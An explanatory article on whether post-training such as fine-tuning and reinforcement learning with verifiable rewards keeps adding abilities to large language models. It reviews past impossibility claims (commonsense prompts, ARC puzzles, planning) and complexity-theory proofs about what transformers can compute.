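# Can fine-tuning keep unlocking new abilities in large language models, or are some tasks beyond them?

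## What exactly is in dispute?

A large language model (LLM), such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of a text. They usually train it further to answer questions, reason or act. Researchers have repeatedly named tasks they thought LLMs could not do, and later models or training methods have often succeeded at them. It is hard to tell whether any such task is out of reach, partly because "the model cannot do this" has several meanings. Distinguishing them requires some knowledge of how a model is made.

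### How a model is made and used

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Nearly all current models use a network design called the transformer, in which each position in the text draws information from other positions. One run through the network's layers, called a forward pass, gives the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The software picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Because the choice involves chance, a model can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next.

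Training adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions. In pretraining, the network predicts the next token of an existing text, and an algorithm shifts the weights to make the true token more probable. The Allen Institute for AI published every stage of training for its Olmo 3 family of models, which gives an idea of the scale. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that the larger version has 32 billion weights and was trained on 5.5 trillion tokens, followed by shorter stages on selected mathematics and code and on long documents. This took about 47 days on up to 1,024 processors and produced the base model. All the later training took about nine days. The team deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in the base model's training data, so a base model of this kind has already learned from more than raw web text.

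Fine-tuning is any further training of those weights, and developers call the whole later stage post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on prompts paired with good answers, still by predicting the next token, and learns to produce similar answers. Olmo 3 then goes through preference training, in which the model sees a better and a worse answer to the same prompt and learns to favour the better one.

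Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs a way to check answers, but no example answers. The model makes a batch of attempts at a problem, a program marks each one, and the update makes the successful attempts more likely. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, define the reward as 1 if the final answer is exactly correct and 0 otherwise, and training maximises the average reward. The task must therefore be one that a program can check. This mostly rules out open-ended helpfulness, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning in practice. If every attempt at a problem fails, there is nothing to reinforce, a difficulty central to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026). Very easy problems also teach little, and the Olmo 3 team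 discarded them, according to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the project's energy use. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called RLVR the "de facto new major stage" of training in a review of 2025 that Willison (2025) quoted on his weblog.

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The procedure can be identical to SFT except for the source of the answers. Li and Liu (2026) emphasise in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* that imitation can carry over behaviour that the student would rarely or never have produced by itself, provided that the examples contain it.

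Users can also affect what a finished model achieves without changing its weights. They can prompt it to write out intermediate steps before its answer, called a chain of thought, which gives it many more forward passes and lets it reread its partial results. If they give it tools, it can write a short program, run it and read the output. Many recent models write a long chain of thought unprompted, which developers call thinking.

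Training affects how good the written steps are. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) tested three successive versions of a small Olmo 3 model, taken after SFT, after preference training and after RLVR. Each version received steps that another had written for an addition problem, then gave a final answer. All three were right more often with steps from the RLVR version, and they did about equally well when given the same steps. At least on these short sums, RLVR had improved the model's ability to write useful steps more than its ability to use them.

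### Four meanings of "cannot"

Someone who says a model cannot do a task may mean that it failed on a particular prompt, that no known prompt or light training brings out the ability, that a particular training procedure does not teach it, or that no setting of the weights would let the model do it. Adding numbers can illustrate all four meanings, because researchers have published evidence on each.

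Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, gave Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, strings such as "251 + 613 + 392 + 137 =" and scored the number it wrote next. It was right 99% of the time with two three-digit numbers, 26% with five, and 1% with eleven. They attribute the drop to carries, which come from the right, while the model writes the leftmost digit first. In 147 + 255, the first digit of the answer, 4, depends on a carry that begins in the units column, but the models they studied behaved as if they looked only one column ahead. Adding more numbers produces larger carries, so looking one column ahead is less often enough to determine the correct digit.

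These failures occurred on prompts that left no room for intermediate steps. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models look up a value for each word in a list and report the total. When they had to answer directly, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, with 670 billion and about a trillion weights, could not reliably total more than six values. GPT-5, with thinking, managed 2,176. GPT-5 differs from those two models in many ways besides its chain of thought, but DeepSeek-R1, the thinking version of DeepSeek-V3, also managed more than 100.

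It is a stronger claim that nobody has found a prompt that works, though its strength depends on how thoroughly people have searched. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues at Google (2026) asked leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. Accuracy dropped well below 100% as the numbers grew, and several other prompts did not do significantly better. A version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code was far more accurate, and its remaining errors came from not using the tool or from miscopying the result. So whether Gemini "can" add long numbers depends on whether the code counts as part of the system. Bie and colleagues thought that training aimed at addition could probably deal with the models' addition errors.

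Training may fail to teach a model a task for reasons that have little to do with the task. Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* describes an experiment in which Tom Goldstein of the University of Maryland and his colleagues trained transformers to add numbers of up to 20 digits, then tested them on 100-digit numbers. Accuracy was about 3% when the digits were fed in the ordinary way. A modest change, giving each digit extra information about its position, raised accuracy to 98%.

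Showing that no setting of the weights could do a task requires a mathematical proof, and a proof holds only under its assumptions. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs*, studied transformers that write the sum of a list directly after the equals sign. If the network has a fixed number of layers and stores each internal number in a small, fixed number of bits, the width it needs grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the list and of its numbers, which puts the task out of reach for long inputs. If the number of bits instead grows slowly, with the logarithm of the input length, a network of constant size can add lists of any length. The researchers consider this second case a fair model of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but doesn't show whether training would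 find them. Expressivity is the term for what some setting of the weights could compute, and learnability is the term for what a given training procedure will find in practice.

If no weights can do a task at a certain length, no training will teach it at that length and no prompt will bring it out. But prompting can fail where training would succeed, and training can fail even when suitable weights exist. Llama-3-8B's 1% on eleven numbers could therefore be due to anything from a poorly chosen prompt to a mathematical barrier, and on its own it is evidence only for the weakest of these claims.

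### What the claim is about

Claims of impossibility also differ in whether they apply to one model or to the transformer design itself. In early 2023 a team led by Nouha Dziri of the Allen Institute for AI found that GPT-4 multiplied two four-digit numbers correctly only 4% of the time, Quanta Magazine reports. A later model could do better. The same article describes a proof by Binghui Peng and colleagues that transformers cannot solve certain tasks that require chaining many facts together. Better training would not remove that limit, as long as the proof's assumptions hold.

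Other claims concern the whole approach of learning from text. In a 2023 talk that Sinha and colleagues cite, the computer scientist Yann LeCun discussed whether language models need sensory grounding for meaning and understanding. If they do, replacing the transformer with another network would not help, because the problem would be what the network learns from. A model trained with RLVR learns from a program that checks its answers as well as from text, so an argument about next-token prediction alone may no longer apply to it.

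Writers can easily shift from claims about the models they tested to claims about LLMs in general. Baeumel and colleagues tested three models with seven or eight billion weights and concluded that their findings reveal "fundamental limitations" of LLMs, but they left open whether larger models look further ahead and whether targeted training would fix the problem. Sinha and colleagues were more cautious, calling their running-sum results "observations about current LLMs, and not inherent properties of transformers".

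### How many attempts?

A model's output varies between attempts, so the question of whether it can solve a problem often has no yes-or-no answer. Researchers therefore use pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For a problem it solves in 1% of attempts, pass@1 is 0.01 and pass@256 is 1 − 0.99^256, or about 0.92.

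| Chance of success per attempt | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 | pass@1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.92 | more than 0.99 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.016 | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| 0.01% | 0.0001 | 0.0016 | 0.025 | 0.10 |

Whether the model in the top row can do the task depends on how many answers are sampled. A person who asks once will correctly conclude that it cannot, while a laboratory that samples 256 answers and has a program to pick out the correct one will correctly conclude that it can.

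There is also no natural limit on how many attempts to count. A language model gives at least a tiny probability to practically every sequence of tokens, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write any answer. Yue and colleagues concede that even random tokens would hit on a correct solution if the number of attempts, k, were astronomically large, and they use k = 256 as a practical stand-in for the upper limit of what a model can reach. Li and Liu conclude more generally that what a model can do depends on the model, the sampling method, the scoring method and the computing budget. A behaviour that is unreachable now may become reachable if any of these changes.

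Another difficulty with large values of k is that a model may reach the right answer to a mathematics problem by faulty reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes counting an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. Yue and colleagues checked by hand 25 school-level problems that a base model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. They found at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of them, so luck explains little of that result.

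### The two questions

One question is whether the tasks that people have declared out of reach are really impossible, and if so, for which target and in what sense. Another is whether further training keeps adding abilities. This second question matters in practice because, in Karpathy's account, which Willison also quotes, most of the progress of 2025 came from longer reinforcement learning runs on models of about the same size as before.

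On the first question, one camp, prominent in Quanta Magazine's account, holds that mathematical bounds limit what transformers can do, because a model of any size will fail on hard enough versions of a task. Another camp, which includes Sinha and colleagues, holds that many apparent failures of reasoning are mistakes in carrying out a long procedure, and that larger models and more thinking make these mistakes rarer.

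The effect of reinforcement learning "remains debated", according to *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026). Some researchers, including Yue and colleagues, think that current RLVR mainly makes a model more likely to produce solutions its base model could already find. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* takes the opposing view that suitably arranged training can enable a model to solve problems its base model failed to solve in the same large number of attempts. Li and Liu reject the choice between methods and ask whether a training pipeline supplies something, such as search, tools or new information, that changes what the model can reach.

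## Which tasks were said to be out of reach, and what happened?

Critics of language models usually give examples of what the models get wrong, so anyone can test later models on them. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published two lists of such examples in 2020, the second with a colleague, and others have since tried many of them on newer models.

### Everyday reasoning

The first list appeared in January 2020 in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, an essay by Gary Marcus for the online magazine The Gradient. GPT-2 was an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights, trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. It continued whatever text it was given, so Marcus tested it with unfinished sentences. When a prompt described two trophies on a table, then another being added, and ended with "the total number is", GPT-2 answered five. For four plates with one cookie on each, it gave a total of 24. It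 completed "I grew up in Hamburg. I speak fluent" with "English". Its accuracy was about 20.6% on a pilot benchmark Marcus had presented the month before.

Marcus wrote that GPT-2 had no idea what it was talking about, a flaw that "precludes both natural language understanding and reasoning". He also wrote that keeping track of objects and events over time "lies outside the scope of GPT-2". He was more guarded about the general approach of learning from huge amounts of text with little built in. He called GPT-2 an experiment in that approach, wrote that "so far it has failed", and said it was therefore time "to consider investing in different approaches".

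OpenAI announced GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, a few months later. That August, Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, described six of its failures in *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020). OpenAI had not given them access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the prompts. In one, a thirsty person with a cold pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, sniffs it, smells nothing and drinks it. GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead." In another, a dining table is too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3's solution was to remove the door by cutting it in half with a table saw.

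A third example came from a story in Eugene Charniak's 1972 doctoral thesis. Penny tells Janet not to buy Jack a top because he already has one, and the story breaks off at "He will". The expected ending is that Jack will make Janet take the top back, but GPT-3 wrote that he would "get a top". Marcus and Davis commented that the problem, nearly 50 years old, "remains outside the scope of AI natural-language technology". They concluded more broadly that more data makes a model more fluent but "does not make for trustworthy intelligence".

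The six failures came from a larger set, which Marcus and Davis (2020) published as *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*. Of 157 tests, they judged 71 continuations reasonable, 70 clearly unreasonable and 16 flawed. They called these totals "essentially meaningless" because they had designed the prompts to be hard and had dropped any that a game running on a version of GPT-3 handled well. They also knew that wording mattered. GPT-3 correctly identified the grape juice as safe when the prompt presented the story as a multiple-choice question about dangerous mixtures. They objected that nobody can tell in advance which wording will work.

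In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander tried nine of the GPT-2 prompts and the six GPT-3 failures on a newer version of GPT-3. Alexander (2022) reports in *My Bet* that it got five to seven of the nine right, depending on how strictly they are marked, and he scored it 4.5 out of six on the others. It counted three trophies and four cookies, and it proposed taking the legs off the table. He also tried a similar example of each GPT-2 prompt, in case OpenAI had trained the model on Marcus's own sentences.

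Alexander thought some of the remaining failures came from faulty prompts. The newer GPT-3 completed "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish". But Americans seldom tell one another that they speak fluent English, so a writer who mentions a language probably means another one. When he asked instead for the likely first language of someone who grew up in Trenton, the model wrote "English". The failure was therefore of the weakest kind, since it was limited to one particular prompt.

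Davis and Marcus, who wrote the list, then ran a fuller test. In *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022), they gave 80 of their 2020 prompts to the newer version of GPT-3. By strict marking, it succeeded on 50%, up from 45% two years earlier. The answers were less bizarre and wandered less, but some were worse. When asked how many frogs were on a log after two of the six left and three joined, the old version correctly answered seven, but the new one answered five.

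They also pointed out that Alexander had tried only prompts that the older model failed, so he could detect improvement but not deterioration. This bias can be large. If a model answers every prompt correctly half the time, at random, then the same model will get about half of its failed prompts right on a second run. Alexander's 4.5 out of six is higher than that, but with only six prompts the difference could be luck.

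Alexander credited the gains to size. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus (2022) identified the newer version as InstructGPT, which OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effects of size and fine-tuning. Marcus accepted that some examples now worked but maintained that the general problems remained.

GPT-4, released in March 2023, answered all fifteen prompts that Alexander had used. The prompts had been online for some time by then, and OpenAI does not disclose its training data, so GPT-4 may have been trained on them. It also answered a few reworded versions, though that is a small check. Nobody seems to have run the whole set of 80 on GPT-4 in the same way.

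In *somewhat contra marcus on ai scaling*, Alexander (2022) reports that he put the questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right, compared with 63% for GPT-3. He gave a 66% chance that before 2030 a language model based on deep learning would make few or no embarrassing errors on practical reasoning problems, for instance by doing better than a ten-year-old. He gave only a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence would arrive without another major change of approach.

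### A bet about pictures

Alexander was confident that such errors would go away, which led to a bet about pictures rather than Marcus's prompts. DALL-E 2, OpenAI's 2022 image generator, drew the right objects but often combined them wrongly. Asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander expected a slightly better language model to solve most of these problems. A reader called Vitor replied that DALL-E 2 failed because it lacked an internal model of the world, and that truly solving the problem "seems AI-complete to me", meaning about as hard as building general artificial intelligence.

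In June 2022 they bet $100 on a test with five prompts. One called for a library scene in stained glass, in which a raven holding a key in its mouth sits on a woman's shoulder. On June 1, 2025, the best available system would draw ten pictures for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, at least one of the ten pictures was correct in every detail, which is a pass@10 of at least 60% in the terms of the previous section.

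Alexander (2025), in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, reports that DALL-E 2 managed none of the five prompts. Three months into the bet, he announced that Google's Imagen had won it for him, but professional image labellers credited it with only one. DALL-E 3 got two in January 2024. On the final day, ChatGPT 4o got all five, each on its first try, and the agreed judge accepted the result. Marcus, in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* (2025), accepted that Alexander had won the bet on its specific terms but disputed the claim that AI had mastered combining parts into wholes. Alexander also reported that 4o still failed on a longer prompt, in which a fox with lipstick, a basketball and a newspaper also carried a raven with a key.

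The bet had a fixed test, a deadline and a judge, all chosen before anyone knew the answer. This proved useful when Alexander claimed victory prematurely. He counted three prompts as correct, exactly the number he needed, but the labellers looked at the same pictures and rejected two of the three.

### The ARC puzzles

Marcus and Davis chose examples that a model had already failed. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, tried to build a test that would resist memorisation. His Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), published in 2019 and now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids in which an unstated rule, such as rotating or recolouring a shape, turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules differ from puzzle to puzzle, so memorising old answers helps little.

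The best entry in a 2023 contest solved 30% of ARC's hidden puzzles. GPT-4o, a leading model of mid-2024, scored about 5%. In December 2024 the ARC Prize foundation, which runs the test, reported 75.7% for a preview of OpenAI's o3, and 87.5% with far more computing power. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train o3 to write long chains of thought. The training also included some of ARC's public practice puzzles, so the gain did not come from general reasoning practice alone.

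ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of the same kind, followed in 2025, and that year's contest winner scored 24.03%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner in December 2026 scored 91.25% and that three other teams passed 85%. Contest entries must run offline on limited hardware, so these teams could not use the largest commercial models.

Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes one of the leading systems, which uses an open language model with 176 billion weights, compressed to fit the permitted hardware. For each puzzle, several copies of the model independently write short programs that turn the first grid into the second, then test them on the examples. Another stage inspects the results and revises the proposed answers. The system scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard. Frieder credits a combination of many design and training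 choices, including reinforcement learning to train the weights in one of the submissions.

Chain of thought and program-writing explain part of the rise, but not necessarily all of it. Faisal mentions a model with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. That is above the previous year's winning score, though the two leaderboards use different puzzles. Some of the progress on ARC-AGI-2 may therefore come from methods that suit these puzzles and have little to do with large language models.

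ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the grids with small turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, guess the goal, learn how the game responds to each action and plan a way to win. People can solve all of the games, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 2026).

Scores on this version depend heavily on what the software around the model lets it remember. ARC Prize's standard setup lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. A second setup, the provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it grows long. In July, OpenAI (2026) reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* that these two features tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. With them, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level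 under the standard setup.

| Model | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (by December 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (by December 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

In early December, Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score under the standard setup, at 81.2%. ARC Prize and Faisal report these figures, which all come from ARC Prize's own testing.

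The adapter does not change the model's weights. A low score under the standard setup showed only that a model failed under one way of running it. Newer models have also improved under the standard setup, so memory alone does not explain the results. ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking them. It needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Letting it reason longer made the whole test cheaper under the standard setup, because it won the games in fewer moves.

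Smaller systems are further behind. The best contest entry on the ARC-AGI-3 games scored 72.56%, and the $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed. Frieder's system for these games tries short series of actions and records confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files it can consult later. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard without training any weights on the test games.

ARC Prize presents each version of ARC-AGI as a measure of the remaining gap between current AI and human abilities, and it expects to replace each version as models improve. Each version has therefore amounted to a claim that models cannot do its tasks yet, rather than that they never will. ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, is meant to test whether systems can come up with new ideas rather than apply known ones.

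### Planning

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, and his colleagues made a stronger claim. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), they argued that "auto-regressive LLMs cannot, by themselves, do planning or self-verification". Auto-regressive means writing token by token. One of their reasons was that a model uses the same amount of computation on every token, however hard the problem, whereas finding a plan can require a long search. They proposed letting the model suggest plans and having separate software check them.

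Planning here means producing a sequence of actions, chosen from a given list, that leads from a starting state to a goal. A program can check every step. In Blocksworld, the standard example, a hand moves one block at a time to turn one arrangement of stacks into another. Kambhampati's group also used a disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld, in which the actions have unrelated names. The problems are logically identical, but a model can no longer rely on training text about stacking blocks.

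Valmeekam and colleagues (2023) found in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* that GPT-4 produced a correct plan about 12% of the time on average across their test domains. By 2024 the best ordinary LLM solved 62.6% of the Blocksworld problems, but no ordinary LLM reached 5% on the disguised version of those problems.

OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, did much better. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, found that it solved 97.8% of Blocksworld problems and 52.8% of Mystery Blocksworld problems, but only about 24% of larger Blocksworld problems that needed at least 20 moves. They treated o1 as a new kind of system, a "large reasoning model", because OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to make it reason at length before answering. A model that writes thousands of tokens before its plan can use more computation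 on harder problems, so one of the reasons behind the original claim is much weaker for o1.

*The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compared GPT-5 with LAMA, an established planning program, on tasks of the kind used in planning competitions. GPT-5 did about as well as LAMA. When the researchers disguised the names in the tasks, every language model they tested did worse, but the drop was smaller than earlier studies had found for older models.

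How far this refutes Kambhampati depends on whether o1 and GPT-5 count as "auto-regressive LLMs by themselves". They still write one token at a time, and they produced these plans without an outside checker. But they had been through a kind of training that the models he was criticising had received little of. Late-2026 models also win nearly all of the ARC-AGI-3 games under the adapter. Those games require planning too, but the player has to discover the rules, which a formal planner is given in advance.

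### Failures that have lasted

Models still get some easy questions wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues at Google, 2026) contains 544 questions that are easy for people, built from questions that some model had already got wrong. Of the 18 models tested in November 2026, the five best answered between 96% and 98% correctly on a single try. Their average was 86% when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

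Part of that fall is arithmetic. This measure is the reverse of pass@k, since a single failure counts against the model. A model with a 97% chance of success on each of five independent tries has only an 86% chance of succeeding on all five. The drop therefore shows that a user who relies on many answers in a row will meet errors more often than a single-try score suggests, but not that 14% of the questions are beyond these models. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks hide a model's worst performance by measuring its best.

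Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Additional reasoning helped far less with these than with text, because a longer chain of thought cannot do much once a model has misread the picture.

Models have improved even less at judging research ideas. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026) gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for a human judge. Guessing would average 50%, but with only 92 pairs a guesser would usually score between about 40% and 60%, so even the best result is only weak evidence of any skill at the task.

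Sarah Wang repeated the test on newer models in November 2026. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra, which won every ARC-AGI-3 game under the adapter, scored below chance. The test had too few pairs to show that the newer models are worse judges, but it gave no evidence that they are better.

The tasks that models came to master have answers a program can check, such as whether a grid is correct or a plan reaches its goal, so developers can train models on them using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. No program can check which of two research proposals will turn out to be more useful, and even experts disagree about it. This may help explain why progress on other tasks has not carried over to this one, though a few months of results are not enough to tell whether the failure will last.

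### Claims and outcomes

In the last column, "not yet" means the claim was about existing models or results so far. "Never" means the claim ruled out success for a whole approach, no matter how far developers took it.

| Claim | Date | Outcome by December 2026 | "Not yet" or "never"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's failures rule out understanding and reasoning in it, and its approach has failed so far (Marcus, in The Gradient) | January 2020 | GPT-4 answered the nine prompts that Alexander reused, in 2023 | Not yet, for the approach |
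| More data does not make for trustworthy intelligence (Marcus and Davis) | August 2020 | GPT-4 answered all six published failures in 2023; whether the general problem is gone remains disputed | Never, for more data alone |
| Getting every detail of a picture right is "AI-complete" (Vitor, in Alexander) | June 2022 | ChatGPT 4o passed the agreed test in June 2025 but failed a harder prompt | Not yet |
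| New puzzles expose a gap between AI and people (Chollet and ARC Prize) | 2019, with new versions in 2025 and 2026 | 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2; 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with the adapter and 81.2% without | Not yet |
| Auto-regressive LLMs cannot plan by themselves (Kambhampati and colleagues) | 2024 | GPT-5 matched an established planner in 2025; disguised tasks remained harder | Never, for LLMs without outside help |
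| Leading models are unreliable on easy questions (Kelly and colleagues) | November 2026 | Stands, at 86% when answers must be consistent | Not yet |
| Models judge research proposals worse than people do (Baig, Joren and Benton) | August 2026 | Stands; newer models did no better in November | Not yet |

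## What do proofs about transformers rule out?

Most of the failures in the previous section were observed in particular models, and later models overcame many of them. A proof can rule out success for every setting of the weights, if its assumptions hold. The most developed proofs concern a single forward pass.

### One pass through the network

In a forward pass, a transformer runs its layers in order, and each layer processes all positions in the text at once. A longer text adds work within each layer but doesn't add layers, so the number of sequential steps is fixed. Computer scientists study this kind of computation with Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple gates that turn input bits into output bits. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, and a constant-depth circuit gets no deeper as the input grows.

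AC0 is the class of problems that constant-depth circuits can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates. Each gate may take any number of inputs, and the number of gates may grow polynomially with input length. TC0 also allows threshold gates, which output 1 when a weighted sum of their inputs exceeds a set value. A single threshold gate can compute whether most of the bits in a string are 1s, which AC0 circuits cannot do for strings of every length.

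The complexity class that bounds a transformer depends on how a proof models attention, the operation by which each position draws information from others. Real models use soft attention, in which each position takes a weighted average over many others. Early proofs used hard attention, in which each position reads exactly one. Michael Hahn proved in 2020 that a hard-attention transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot compute parity (whether the number of 1s is odd) for arbitrarily long strings. He showed that fixing a few well-chosen bits can draw all the attention to them, so that the network's output no longer depends on most of the others, although parity depends on every bit. Yiding Hao and colleagues later showed that AC0 circuits can simulate every transformer of this kind.

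In 2023, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed that TC0 circuits can simulate a forward pass of a transformer with soft attention if the number of bits in each internal number grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. Feng and colleagues' networks, which add lists of any length, rely on the same assumption. If the number of bits is fixed and the network rounds after every operation, even a transformer with soft attention stays within AC0. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) traces how such details can reverse a result.

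The simulation theorems are proved, as are the 1980s results that parity and majority lie outside AC0, but many claims about what lies outside TC0 rest on conjectures. Suppose someone shuffles five cups according to a long list of instructions and asks for their final order. Circuits of two-input gates can work this out if their depth grows with the logarithm of the list's length, which puts the problem in a class called NC1. It is among the hardest problems in that class, so if TC0 and NC1 differ, no transformer can follow arbitrarily long lists in one pass. Complexity theorists generally believe they differ, but Altabaa and colleagues still listed this as a conjecture in October 2026. The claim that one pass cannot determine whether a path connects two points in a large network also depends on similar conjectures.

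Some limits on transformers can be proved without relying on a conjecture. *Algorithmic Task Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers* (Davidovich and Ringel, 2026) cites the bound that Binghui Peng and two colleagues proved for transformers with several layers. The paper also points out that the number of operations in a forward pass grows with the square of the input length, so a forward pass cannot carry out a task that needs more than that.

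All of these theorems concern inputs of unlimited length. A large enough network can handle any fixed length, if only by storing a table of answers, and the theorems do not identify the length at which a particular model will start to fail.

### Parity, in one pass and step by step

Parity shows how much the assumptions matter. The string 1101 contains three 1s, so its parity is odd. A circuit can compute this with one layer of threshold gates that test whether the string has at least one 1, at least two, at least three and at least four. Their outputs are 1, 1, 1 and 0. A final gate adds these with alternating signs, 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 = 1, and outputs 1, meaning odd, because the sum is above one half. For an even number of 1s, the sum would be 0. Longer strings need more gates but no more layers, so parity belongs to TC0.

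Pablo Barceló and colleagues proved that transformers, too, can compute parity in one pass if their attention averages evenly over the best-matching positions. Hahn's impossibility result therefore depends on hard attention and does not carry over to transformers in general. Parity is still difficult to learn in practice, because flipping any single bit changes the answer, and training rarely finds weights that make the output so sensitive.

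With a chain of thought, the model can write a running answer after each bit. For 1101 it would write odd, even, even, odd. Each entry depends only on the previous entry and one new bit, so a single pass can easily compute it. The extra passes supply the sequential steps that a single pass lacks, without making the network deeper. A string of a thousand bits takes a thousand steps. The same method works for the cups if the model writes down their order after every shuffle.

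A transformer can carry out any computation by writing out the intermediate steps. The standard mathematical model of a computer, the Turing machine, has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules. A transformer can simulate this machine by recording three things at every step: the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction the head moved. To work out the next step, the transformer looks back through the record for the current state and the symbol last written in the current cell. Jorge Pérez and two colleagues proved in 2019 that suitable weights exist. Merrill and Sabharwal later showed that if the number of written steps may grow polynomially with the length of the input, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time.

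Chain of thought therefore removes the TC0 limit if the text can be as long as the calculation requires, so the circuit bounds mainly constrain models that must answer immediately. Hard problems still take many steps, and a real model has a limited context window (the amount of text it can read at once) and some chance of error at each token.

### Seven theories put to the test

Circuit classes are one of several ways to predict what a single pass can do. Altabaa and colleagues compared seven theories on 19 tasks, and wrote their own proofs where the literature had gaps. The tasks included majority, parity, binary addition, looking up the item at a given position, checking nested brackets, and finding paths in a network.

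| Theory | What it takes a transformer to be |
|---|---|
| Star-free | Each position reads exactly one earlier position |
| AC0 | Each position reads exactly one other position, earlier or later |
| TC0 | Each position averages over all the others |
| C-RASP | A program that can only count earlier positions with some property |
| MPC | Many computers that exchange limited messages but compute without limit |
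| BAPO | A narrow channel from the earlier part of the text to the later part |
| Sensitivity | A learner that struggles when many single-bit changes alter the answer |

The first six theories concern what a network could compute, and Sensitivity concerns what training will find. Their predictions often differ. The three theories with hard attention (Star-free, AC0 and BAPO) predict that majority is hard, and the other four predict that it is easy. TC0, MPC and BAPO predict that parity is easy, and the rest predict that it is hard. Only C-RASP predicts trouble with one-hop induction, in which the model finds the last earlier occurrence of the current symbol and reports the symbol that followed it. In C-RASP, a position cannot choose where to look based on what is there. Altabaa and colleagues proved that C-RASP needs exponentially large programs for a retrieval task that a single soft-attention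 unit of modest size can perform.

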